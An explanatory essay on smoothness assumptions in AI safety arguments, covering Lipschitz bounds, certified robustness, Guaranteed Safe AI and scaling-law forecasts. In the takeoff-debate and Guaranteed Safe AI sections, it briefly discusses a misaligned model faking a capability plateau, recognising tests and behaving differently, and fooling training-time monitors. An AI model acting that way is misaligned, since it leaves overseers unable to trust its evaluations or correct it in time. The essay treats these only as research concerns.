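# Smoothness assumptions in AI safety arguments and how abrupt capability gains break them

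## What it means to assume smoothness

A smoothness assumption is the premise that one quantity changes only a little when another changes a little, so that untested cases resemble nearby tested ones. Most engineering depends on such assumptions, as do many arguments that an artificial intelligence (AI) system is safe, or that people will notice danger from AI early enough to act. Those arguments become less reliable when AI systems gain abilities abruptly, though "abruptly" can mean several things, which do not all cause the same problems.

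Suppose an engineer load-tests a steel bridge deck by parking trucks on it, and measures a sag of 4 millimetres under 10 tonnes and 8 millimetres under 20. The engineer expects a sag of about 7 millimetres under 17 tonnes without testing it, because a steel deck within its working range sags only a limited amount further with each added tonne. The two measurements alone would not justify that expectation.

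### Continuity and rate bounds

In mathematics, continuity means the absence of sudden breaks. A function, which is a rule that assigns an output to each input, is continuous at a point if keeping the input close enough to that point keeps the output within any chosen distance, however small, of its value there. The definition doesn't specify how close the input must be. If the input is a weight, the margin might be a tonne or a billionth of a gram, and it might differ from one point to the next.

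This makes continuity almost useless for drawing conclusions from tests. A sag curve could follow the straight line through both measurements except near 15 tonnes, where it climbs to a metre and comes back down within one gram of load. That curve is physically absurd, but it is continuous and agrees with both tests. Adding tests doesn't help, because a narrower spike can always fit between two neighbouring measurements. *Global Continuous Optimization with Error Bound and Fast Convergence* (Kawaguchi, Maruyama and Zheng, 2016) describes the same obstacle for computer searches for the highest value of an unknown function. No number of evaluations can guarantee getting near the maximum, because it may sit on an arbitrarily high and narrow peak.

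A cap on the slope repairs the inference. The usual form is a Lipschitz bound, after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz:

$$|f(x_1) - f(x_2)| \le L\,|x_1 - x_2| \quad \text{for all } x_1, x_2 \text{ in the range}$$

Here *f* is the output and *L* is the most the output can change per unit of input. Suppose the engineer knows that *L* is 1 millimetre per tonne. From the 4 millimetres measured at 10 tonnes, the sag can rise by at most 1 millimetre for each tonne added. At loads below 20 tonnes, it can exceed the 8 millimetres measured there by at most 1 millimetre for each tonne removed. The two limits meet at 17 tonnes and 11 millimetres, so no load between the tests can produce a sag above 11 millimetres, which rules out the metre-high spike. This worst case is 5 millimetres above the average of the two readings, and halving the distance between tests would cut that margin to 2.5 millimetres.

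*L* is often hard to find. Kawaguchi and colleagues note that it is unknown in many applications, including complex physics simulators, and *Combining Bayesian Optimization and Lipschitz Optimization* (2018) lists the lack of a valid *L* as a major drawback of the whole method. Tests alone give only a lower bound on *L*, because the function may be steeper between the measured points than the steepest slope they show (0.4 millimetres per tonne on the bridge). An upper bound has to come from elsewhere, such as a theory of the material, and may fail outside the range where that theory applies. Steel, for example, stops behaving as it did under light loads once it passes its elastic limit.

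### Which quantity, as a function of which

Unlike the bridge, which has one obvious input and one obvious output, AI systems have many of each, and naming them requires a few terms. In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, using a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training sets those values in many small steps. At each step, a program computes the loss, a measure of how badly the model is doing on some data, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task repeatedly, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Compute is the amount of arithmetic all this takes. A benchmark is, in the words of *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, a "grab-bag of tasks" with a scoring rule, usually the fraction completed.

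"The model is smooth" is therefore an unfinished sentence. *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints* (2020) finishes it properly: the paper concerns smoothness with respect to a model's inputs and sets aside smoothness with respect to its parameters. Safety arguments assume smoothness along at least four axes:

- The input to a fixed model: a certificate, which is a proof that a model keeps some property for every input in a stated region, often relies on a cap on how fast the output can change.
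- The resources used in training: forecasts of what a larger model will be able to do assume that ability follows compute, data and model size along a curve that researchers fitted to smaller models.
- The difference between test and use: a developer who tests a model today and deploys it next month, perhaps with more training or better tools, assumes that the system in use still resembles the one in the test.
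- Calendar time: the case for a gradual takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, assumes that each year's systems are close enough to the last year's for people to adapt.

Smoothness along one of these axes does not imply smoothness along the others. Small changes to a model's input could produce only small changes in its output, while a successor built with slightly more compute does something entirely new. Even a modest-sounding smoothness assumption can be wrong, as happened on the input axis. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that the smoothness assumption behind many older methods does not hold for deep neural networks.

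### Three things people call a discontinuity

A jump is a change that finer sampling of the horizontal axis would not break into small steps. The textbook example is the Heaviside step function, which is 0 for every negative input and 1 for every positive one. A steep stretch is rapid but continuous. When it is narrower than the spacing between measurements, it produces the same readings as a jump, one low and the next high.

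Suppose a model scores 5% on a benchmark and the next larger one scores 90%. Those results fit both a gradual rise and a sudden jump at any size between the two. Training a model of intermediate size might produce an intermediate score, which would be informative, but we still wouldn't know whether scores rise gradually or jump within the smaller gaps that remain.

Noise does not change this basic position, as work in economics shows. In a regression discontinuity design, a rule assigns people to a programme at a cutoff (summer school for pupils below a certain test score, for instance), and researchers look for a jump in later outcomes at that cutoff. Kamat (2015), in *On Nonparametric Inference in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, proved that under the assumptions most of this literature makes, no test of the jump's size has a higher chance of rejecting a wrong hypothesised size than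 its worst-case chance of rejecting a right one. This is because a world with a jump can be altered only inside a tiny window around the cutoff so that the jump vanishes, and the window can be made so small that a sample of a given size will almost certainly contain nobody from inside it. No analysis of the sample can then tell the two worlds apart.

Those standard assumptions do limit slopes near the cutoff, but the limit and the width of the region where it holds can differ between candidate worlds, so some world is always steep enough to look like a jump. Kamat recovers a valid test for large samples by fixing a single set of limits for all candidate worlds, which is the same step as going from continuity to a known *L*. Bertanha and Moreira (2016), in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, treat this result as one of a wider class. In one of their examples, a sudden drop in average birth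 weight at the mother's first cigarette is indistinguishable from a smooth but steep decline. They agree that restricting slopes removes the impossibility in principle, although in their simulations it did not fix the usual test at finite sample sizes.

People also say "discontinuity" when progress beats a forecast. AI Impacts, a research group that studied the history of technology for clues about AI, defines a discontinuity in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) as progress far above what extrapolation would predict, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came. If a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in 5, or a 95-year discontinuity.

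This quantity depends on the forecast as much as on the technology. By one measure of tonnage, the size of British warships between 1637 and 1876 shows eleven discontinuities of ten years or more if the expected trend is linear or exponential. If the expected trend is hyperbolic, meaning that its growth rate keeps rising, there are none. AI Impacts chose trend shapes by judgment and by default did not search for better-fitting curves. The measure can also miss a real jump. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that if a technology stands still for a century and then makes all of the century's expected progress at once, the discontinuity is zero. The technology ends up where the forecast put it, but anyone who had relied on it changing slowly would still be unprepared.

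### What rescaling an axis can do

How steep a stretch of progress looks depends on the units. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Gregory Lewis, 2026) gives an example. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. In minutes, that version change was a bigger advance than everything from the beginning of computing up to Opus 4.5. In doublings, it was a modest step of about 1.3, with one doubling corresponding to only about 6 percentage points in the share of METR's tasks that a model completes.

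Lewis doubts that either scale is the true one. Existing measures put models in roughly the right order, but the distances between models come largely from modelling choices. This is also true of composite scales. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines many benchmarks into one number to compare models across long periods. On scales of this type, an assumed S-shaped curve relating ability to score determines the distances between models. The choice of tasks also affects how large a gain looks. A model that suddenly solves 60 more of the 300 problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, may have improved greatly at mathematics or, as *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* points out, may have learned one skill that all 60 require.

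A true jump remains after any such relabelling. If the output goes from 5 to 90 without taking the values between, a continuous rescaling that preserves order will send 5 and 90 to two different numbers, and the output will still skip every value between them, though the gap may be smaller. Stretching the horizontal axis doesn't remove the jump either, because the jump happens at a single point, which stretching cannot spread over an interval.

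Finite data can show a large change between two measurements, but not that the change was a true jump. A true jump would be a jump on any scale, whereas the size of a measured change depends on the scale chosen. For a safety argument, a useful bound on AI progress would therefore have to use units tied to the danger itself, such as success at a specified kind of attack, because a general index can rise slowly while the harmful capability rises quickly.

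### Kulveit's cliff

AI safety researchers have long disagreed about whether to expect jumps or only steep stretches. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* recounts how the takeoff debate moved from "fast versus slow" to "continuous versus discontinuous". Jan Kulveit, who works on alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them), later argued in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) that intuitions about continuity are one of the few main factors behind disagreements about AI safety in general, not just those about takeoff. He suspects these intuitions come more from how people do mathematics than from observations of the world, which would explain why years of debate have changed so few minds.

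People who expect a true discontinuity, he wrote, divide systems into those before it and those after it. Systems before it cannot reason far from their training data. They are too weak to kill anyone or to help with alignment, and if they are misaligned, they are bad at hiding it. Systems after it generalise widely and could help solve alignment, but if unaligned they will kill people by default, and they can deceive people without anyone being able to notice. Methods that worked on one side of the discontinuity do not carry over to the other.

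Kulveit argued that continuity implies systems "somewhere in between", such as moderately general systems or systems with some tendency to deceive but little skill at it. Such systems would give researchers more than one try. He imagined a developer who constantly monitors a model's performance on deception tasks during training. Assuming continuity, the model does not go from very bad at deception to lethal in one training step, and overseers can see its performance improving faster and pause training.

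The example depends on more than continuity. Training proceeds in separate steps, and any function defined on separate points is continuous in the mathematical sense, whatever its values. The developer's protection comes from a limit, called a Lipschitz bound, on how much ability can grow in one step or in one interval between checks. The plan to watch for steepening also requires the slope to change gradually, because a Lipschitz bound allows a curve to go from flat to its maximum slope without warning.

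Kulveit described worlds in which each system is well aligned and humans still end up powerless, so he was not claiming that continuity makes AI safe. Commenters on the post made a different point, that ability may rise smoothly and still reach the level at which an AI could kill everyone before it reaches the level at which it could help prevent that. In that case, the intermediate systems would exist but be of little use.

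Another commenter asked whether a climb from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence over 24 hours differs in practice from a discontinuity. Kulveit thought it did, because something able to learn that quickly would probably have had impressive predecessors, and a developer who controls the training run can slow or stop it. The commenter then supposed a radically new reinforcement learning algorithm that reaches preschool level on its first day and superintelligence on its second, with no predecessors to learn from. Kulveit answered that going past roughly human level would still be the developer's choice, and that sensible oversight, perhaps prompted by an earlier, smaller AI disaster, should catch it. A third participant replied that a misaligned system might fake a plateau at human level until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

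One comment put the practical boundary where the change "gets inside your OODA loop", a military term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In the bridge example, this means the rate of change multiplied by the response time must be smaller than the distance left to the dangerous level. If a climb takes 24 hours and the developer checks once a week, the continuity of the curve doesn't help. It might help a great deal if an automatic monitor checks every minute and can halt the run, provided the model is not faking its scores.

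## Certificates that a model behaves the same on nearby inputs

Changes to an image that are too faint for a person to see can make a neural network mislabel it. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. Early defences worked against the attacks their designers had tried, but stronger attacks later broke many of them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) is part of a line of work that tries to avoid this problem with proofs. Such a proof shows that the model behaves the same on every input within a stated distance of a given one, including inputs no attacker has tried.

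### From a rate bound to a safe distance

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. It computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Suppose that for some photograph "cat" leads its nearest rival by *m* points, and that every score is L-Lipschitz, so moving the input a distance *d* changes no score by more than *Ld*. At worst, the move lowers the score for "cat" by *Ld* and raises the rival's by *Ld*. The lead is then *m* − 2*Ld*, and the label cannot change while that is positive:

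$$d < \frac{m}{2L}$$

If the top score leads by *m* = 3 points and each score can change by at most *L* = 2 points per unit of distance, the label holds for any input change smaller than 0.75. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives a somewhat larger distance, *m*/(√2*L*), when *L* limits the movement of the whole list of scores, because two scores then cannot both move by the full amount.

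A large lead guarantees little unless *L* is small. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same small photograph. A conventional network lost its entire 10.2-point lead within a distance of about 0.07, while a network built to have an *L* of 1 had a certificate out to about 0.24.

A network is a chain of layers, and each layer's parameters determine the most it can stretch a change in its input. Multiplying these maximums gives a valid *L* for the whole network, but it is usually far too high. Ten layers that can each double a change give an *L* of 1,024, even if no single change would be doubled by all ten. Designers therefore limit how much each layer can stretch a change, for instance by using layers that rotate their input without stretching it, so that every maximum is 1. Training still has to produce large leads, because certificates based on small leads are correct but nearly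 useless.

### Getting the cap from noise

Randomized smoothing, the method that Cohen and colleagues analysed, works without knowing the network's *L*. A program makes many copies of the image, adds random bell-curve (Gaussian) noise with standard deviation σ to each copy, and runs an ordinary classifier on all of them. The most common label becomes the output. If the classifier gives the top class with probability *p<sub>A</sub>* and the runner-up with probability *p<sub>B</sub>*, the output cannot change within the distance

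$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 0.99 into 2.33 and 0.01 into −2.33. With noise of 0.5 and those two probabilities, *R* is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

This works because moving the image moves the cloud of noisy copies with it. If the move is short compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, which limits how much the vote can change. Cohen and colleagues showed that, with two classes, the top class loses votes fastest when the classifier's boundary is flat and at right angles to the move. Even then, a top class that starts with 99% of the votes still has half of them after a move of 1.16. They also proved that nobody can certify a larger distance from the two probabilities alone.

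Smoothing is a special case of the margin certificate. Cohen and colleagues mention a later result that each class's probability, once transformed by Φ⁻¹, has a Lipschitz bound of 1/σ for any underlying classifier. In the worked case, the lead is 4.65 and *L* is 2, so *m*/(2*L*) is again 1.16. The underlying classifier can change abruptly between nearby inputs, because averaging over the noise spreads those changes out.

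Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates them from a sample, and the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, takes over 1,500 hours of processor time, with up to 100,000 noisy copies per photograph. Adding more noise allows the certificate to cover larger distances but hides more of the picture. In the 2019 experiments, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 67% with noise of 0.25 to 44% with noise of 1.

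### Results on ImageNet since 2019

Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly and certifies out to a given distance. At a distance of 1, an attacker can change one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. Cohen and colleagues built the first certified defence that worked on ImageNet at full resolution, with a certified accuracy of 49% at a distance of 0.5.

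Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) raised that to 74% in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They clean the noisy copies with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, and then train the classifier on the cleaning errors most likely to make it misclassify an image. They certified only 100 ImageNet photographs, so their figures have a sampling error of 4 or 5 points. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) instead design the network so that *L* can't exceed a set limit. The resulting certificates hold with certainty and need only one run of the network. Their largest model has 2 billion parameters.

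| Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Distance 0.14 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, smoothing | – | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, smoothing | – | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |
| Hu and colleagues, built-in cap | 41.2% | – | 22.4% | – | – |

Both routes have improved (the best earlier figure for a built-in cap at a distance of 1 was 14.2%), but smoothing still certifies almost three times as many photographs at that distance as a built-in cap does.

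### What the proof settles, and what it leaves open

The bridge engineer derived the cap on the slope from a theory of steel, whereas the cap for these classifiers comes from the network's own arithmetic or from noise that the designers add. This cap is proved for the function itself, so the function cannot spike between the test points. Certificates of this kind prove smoothness along the input axis or build it in, which makes them much better supported than arguments that only assume it.

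The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, however, and a program that implements it can make errors. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of one published certifier that found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits out to a distance of 1.58, but adversarial examples still existed within that distance. Brau and colleagues also warn that a common method of estimating *L* approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives an *L* that is too small and a certified distance that is too large.

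Even a correctly computed certificate is useful only if the distance between inputs reflects how much their meaning differs. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes almost every pixel value, which can take it far outside the certified region, though any person would call it the same picture. A distance of 3 is enough to erase a decimal point three pixels in size from a photographed prescription, so a model certified out to that distance is guaranteed to give the same output for 1.5 and 15. A certificate also doesn't show that the original label was right, since, as Brau and colleagues put it, a confidently wrong model stays confidently wrong throughout the region.

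For a certificate to help, the dangerous inputs also have to lie in the region it covers. A program can compute a certificate for any input that arrives, but the certificate only shows that the model treats that input and its neighbours the same. This helps against an attacker who has to start from a real stop sign and alter it slightly. But someone who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon can write any request, not just a harmless one with a few letters changed.

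Finally, the certificate holds only if the model doesn't change. Further training changes the parameters the designers used to compute *L*, and it also changes the leads.

### Text and transformers

Certification is harder for language models because text can't change by tiny amounts the way the brightness of a photograph can. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes the usual substitute, edit distance, which is the number of characters that must be replaced, inserted or deleted to turn one text into another. *CluCERT* (2025) instead counts changed tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model processes. Neither count tracks meaning well. Changing one letter turns "Do not mix these chemicals" into "Do now mix these chemicals", and a model certified to give the same answer within one edit must give the same answer to both.

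Certificates for text exist, mostly for classifiers. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, built a network with a Lipschitz bound in edit distance and tested it on sorting news stories by topic. Its certified accuracy was 38.80% at one edit and 13.93% at two.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes a version of smoothing for text. A program makes many copies of the text, deletes each token in each copy with probability *p*, classifies what remains, and takes a vote. If someone edits *r* tokens, the chance that a copy loses all of them is *p<sup>r</sup>*, and the edits cannot affect that copy's vote. The edits therefore shift each class's probability by at most 1 − *p<sup>r</sup>*. If the top class has probability 0.99, the runner-up has 0.01 and *p* is 0.9, the label survives any six edits, but the classifier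 has to work from about a tenth of the text. If *p* is 0.5, with the same class probabilities, the bound doesn't cover even one edit.

These certificates guarantee that a label chosen from a short list stays the same on nearby inputs. They could suit a filter that marks requests as harmful or harmless. It is much less clear what "the same output" would mean for a chatbot's reply, which may run to thousands of tokens.

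The internal design of language models causes a separate difficulty. Most are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers and mix information between tokens in a step called attention. Attention replaces each token's numbers with a weighted average over all the tokens, and in the standard version the weights depend on dot products between that token's numbers and those of the others. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard attention has no global Lipschitz bound.

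The argument is easy to follow with three tokens that are single numbers: 0, *s* and −*s*. The product of the token at 0 with any token is 0, so it weights all three equally and its new value is their average, 0. If it moves slightly above 0, the weights shift towards *s*, and they shift faster when *s* is large. In the simplest form of the calculation, the slope of the new value at 0 is (2*s*² + 1)/3, which is 67 when *s* is 10 and 6,667 when *s* is 100. The slope has no upper limit because *s* can be arbitrarily large.

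Kim and colleagues point out that limiting the range of the inputs restores a bound, so the result doesn't rule out certificates for real models. In practice, the size of the bound matters. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) measured the steepness of attention around particular texts and found that it grew roughly with the fourth root of the length on real text, and with the square root on text designed to be difficult. Going from 100 tokens to 10,000 would therefore make attention about 3 times as steep on real text and 10 times as steep on difficult text. Kim and colleagues proposed a variant that uses distances instead of products and has a global bound, though that bound also grows with length.

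In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers while keeping *L* below a chosen value. A model with 145 million parameters (small by current standards) and an *L* below 10 predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, they had to raise the bound to 10<sup>264</sup>. At that bound, a lead of 10 points would guarantee the label only within a distance of 5 × 10<sup>−264</sup>.

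The model's true sensitivity is probably far below the proved bound. The largest internal value Newhouse and colleagues saw in it was 160, against 148,480 in the baseline, and they concluded that it operates far from the worst case. But a certificate needs a proved bound, and this one is too high to be useful. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks, an older design for images.

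### Checking a controller on a grid

Engineers use the same reasoning for controllers, which are programs that read the state of a machine and choose an action. For a car, the state might be the gap to the vehicle ahead and the closing speed. The engineers define a safety margin *h* for each state, such as the smallest gap that will occur if the controller keeps driving from that state. They prove that *h* is L-Lipschitz and lay a grid over the states so that every state lies within a distance *r* of a grid point. If *h* is at least *Lr* at every grid point, it cannot fall below zero at any state. For example, if *L* is 4 and *r* is 0.05, a margin of 0.2 metres at every grid point guarantees that the margin is not negative at any state in between.

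The number of checks grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 checks. Describing a quadcopter's position, orientation and rates of motion takes 12 variables, which would need 10<sup>24</sup> checks.

The problem is worse for controllers that switch modes. Suppose the car brakes hard when the gap is below 20 metres and otherwise holds its speed. Two states a millimetre apart, one on each side of 20 metres, can lead to outcomes that differ by metres, so no finite *L* holds across the boundary. Now suppose a third mode releases the brakes while the software switches sensors, which happens only between 19.99 and 20 metres. A grid with points every 10 centimetres can miss that mode, and without an *L*, good results on either side don't show that the car is safe in between.

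The remedy is to split the range of states wherever the controller switches and check each piece with its own *L*. This requires a complete list of the switching points. The designers of a hand-written controller may have such a list, but nobody has one for a large learned model that chooses among many separate actions, such as which program to run next.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes proofs about how an AI system affects the world, which is far more ambitious than proving that its outputs stay stable on nearby inputs. The approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier must then prove that the system meets the specification, or bound the probability of harm, assuming the world model is accurate.

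Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests, largely because doing so assumes that behaviour changes smoothly between testing and use. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A self-driving car might cover a million miles without incident, but other drivers might then get used to it and drive more aggressively around it. A deceptive system could recognise a test and behave differently during it. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that better theory will make AI safer, as it did with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

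The obvious difficulty is the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, no one could gather accurate enough data about the starting conditions. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about proposals that would require modelling human biology, which he compares to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think it can replace work on AI safety.

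In reply to Dickson, Agustín Martinez Suñe wrote that the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because a specification can allow some probability of harm as long as the system stays within that limit. Dalrymple and colleagues also ask for cautious world models that include more possible outcomes than will occur. These allowances considerably lower the precision required, but they leave open where an adequate world model would come from, and a probability computed from a model that omits the relevant mechanism is wrong.

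Comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the approach, show how hard this gets. The post's intended uses include AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to directly because they could model and exploit human psychology. One commenter asked how anyone would build a cautious mathematical model of human psychology. Another comment denied that useful models of this type are feasible, and added that monitoring a system in operation would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. The doubt about feasibility is harder to answer than the objection to monitoring, which seems mistaken. The guarantee depends on the world model, so it makes sense to keep checking whether the world still behaves as the model predicts.

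The approach looks most promising for things people built, such as code and circuits. These have exact descriptions, so Dickson's objection is much weaker for them than for biology. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to pursue the approach. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) announced that it had dropped a planned phase of machine-learning research because it expected general AI progress to supply many of the needed capabilities. A later update to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications, and ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware correct.

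### When capabilities jump

A certificate remains true after a jump in AI capability, provided nobody has altered the classifier. If the classifier's label could not change within a distance of 1.16 of an input last year, it still cannot.

Each new model needs its own certificate. The smoothing theorem applies to any classifier, but someone has to estimate the new model's probabilities, and they may be lower. With a built-in cap, *L* can stay the same by design while the leads change. Newhouse and colleagues note that Lipschitz bounds can also limit how much a network's output changes when its parameters change, so a certificate might in principle extend to a lightly updated model. But large gains in ability tend to come from long training runs or new designs, and a bound loose enough to cover such changes would guarantee very little.

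The old model's certificate can also lose its value without becoming false. Suppose a company certifies a malware filter against any six edits because attackers have so far disguised known programs with small changes. If an AI system then appears that writes entirely new malicious programs on request, the theorem still holds, but the attacks now come from outside the region it covers. A proof in the style of Guaranteed Safe AI has the same weakness if a system learns to act through a route that the world model left out, such as persuading its operators. Someone then has to notice the omission without any warning from the original certificate, extend the world model and attempt the proof again.

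## Predicting abilities from training loss

A certificate covers a model that already exists, but a developer who wants to predict a model's abilities before training it has to extrapolate from smaller models. This usually takes two steps. The developer predicts the model's loss from its training compute, then predicts its abilities from that loss. The first step assumes that loss changes smoothly with compute, and the second assumes that abilities change smoothly with loss. The first step has a good record, but safety arguments mostly depend on the second, which has a mixed record.

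### From compute to loss

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text that the developer kept out of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.4, its loss on that word is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. If it gave 0.5, the loss would fall to 0.69. Pretraining loss is the average over every token in the held-out text, and researchers also call it cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

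A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss or ability to compute, data or model size. For loss and compute, the usual form is a power law plus a constant:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

*C* is the compute, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other constants come from fitting the formula to small training runs. Suppose *E* is 1.5, *A* is 1, α is 0.1, and *C* counts multiples of the smallest run. That run ends with a loss of 2.5. Ten times the compute multiplies the removable part of the loss, the part above *E*, by 0.79, which brings the total loss to 2.29. A hundred times the compute brings it to 2.13, and a thousand times to 2.00. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the removable part falls along a straight line, so a developer can draw the line through a few small runs and extend it to larger ones.

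OpenAI predicted the final training loss of GPT-4, released in March 2023, from much smaller runs. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a scaling law to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the large run started, without using partial results. This was a serious test of the formula, and the final loss was very close to the prediction. OpenAI's only justification for extrapolating was that earlier loss curves had stayed regular over many orders of magnitude.

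### From loss to a particular task

Loss is an average over many tokens, and a single ability may affect very few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a multiplication problem, and training raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 99%. The loss on those tokens falls by 4.6 nats, but the average falls by less than 0.0005. The model has gone from almost always wrong to almost always right at multiplication, but a loss reported to three decimal places may not change.

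OpenAI also tried to forecast one ability directly, using HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that solve it. The GPT-4 report describes a second power law, in which the average of −ln(pass rate) falls as compute rises. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and fitted the curve to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

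This method requires small models that solve each problem at least occasionally, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. It is therefore least useful for predicting dangerous abilities that no model has yet shown, which are the most important ones to predict when arguing that a system is safe.

The same report describes a trend that reversed. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model reads about someone who took a bet and has to say whether the decision was right. Accepting a 90% chance of losing $100 for a 10% chance of winning $50 is a bad decision even if the person happens to win. Among OpenAI's earlier models, the larger ones did worse on this task. GPT-4 got almost every question right, though extending the earlier trend would have put it below its predecessors.

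Part of the difficulty comes from how tests turn probabilities into scores. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely a model's score followed its training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the probability of the right answer out of everything the model might have written. That fell to 40% when the score was the right answer's share of the probability assigned to the listed options. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

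Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is "copper". A small model gives it a probability of 2%, gives its closest rival, "iron", 1%, and spreads most of the rest over words that are not among the options. A larger model gives copper 4% but iron 5%, so it gets the question wrong despite doubling the probability of the right answer. To forecast a model's score, we must therefore also forecast how probability moves among the wrong answers, and the loss on the right answer doesn't tell us this. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried the Brier score, which gives partial credit, but it did not restore the relationship, so all-or-nothing marking is not the only cause.

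Average performance across many tasks is easier to predict than performance on a single task. Owen (2024), in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, extrapolated results on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, to models with ten times the compute. The forecasts were off by a mean of 6 percentage points for the average score on a difficult subset, and by 18 points for individual tasks. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) used experiments with a twentieth of the compute to predict two models' average error from loss, but also found individual tasks harder to predict. A safety argument usually concerns an individual task, such as writing working malware, so it needs the harder kind of forecast.

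Two other methods replace general loss with something closer to the task:

- Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used the benchmark scores of about 100 public models to place each model on a few common scales of ability. Several abilities that had seemed to appear unpredictably then followed smooth S-shaped curves. They could also predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks over many steps, from its scores on simpler tests. That is useful for a model that has already taken the simpler tests. For a model nobody has trained, a forecaster must predict those scores first.
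- A model ladder is a series of small models trained with the same recipe as the planned large one. The developer uses them to predict the large model's loss on a task's correct answers, and then to convert that loss into accuracy. In a trial on eight standard tests, with target models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, the forecasts were within 2 points on four tests. On the other four they missed by 6.9 points on average, and scores on those tests also varied a lot between neighbouring points in the same training run.

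Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that task performance followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. In the others it got worse with scale, rose and fell, leapt suddenly, or showed no clear pattern. Apparently harmless changes, such as measuring loss on a different validation text, could change the pattern completely. The good results from ladders are consistent with this finding, since they came from a few well-behaved tests and one fixed recipe, but they are weak evidence about other tests.

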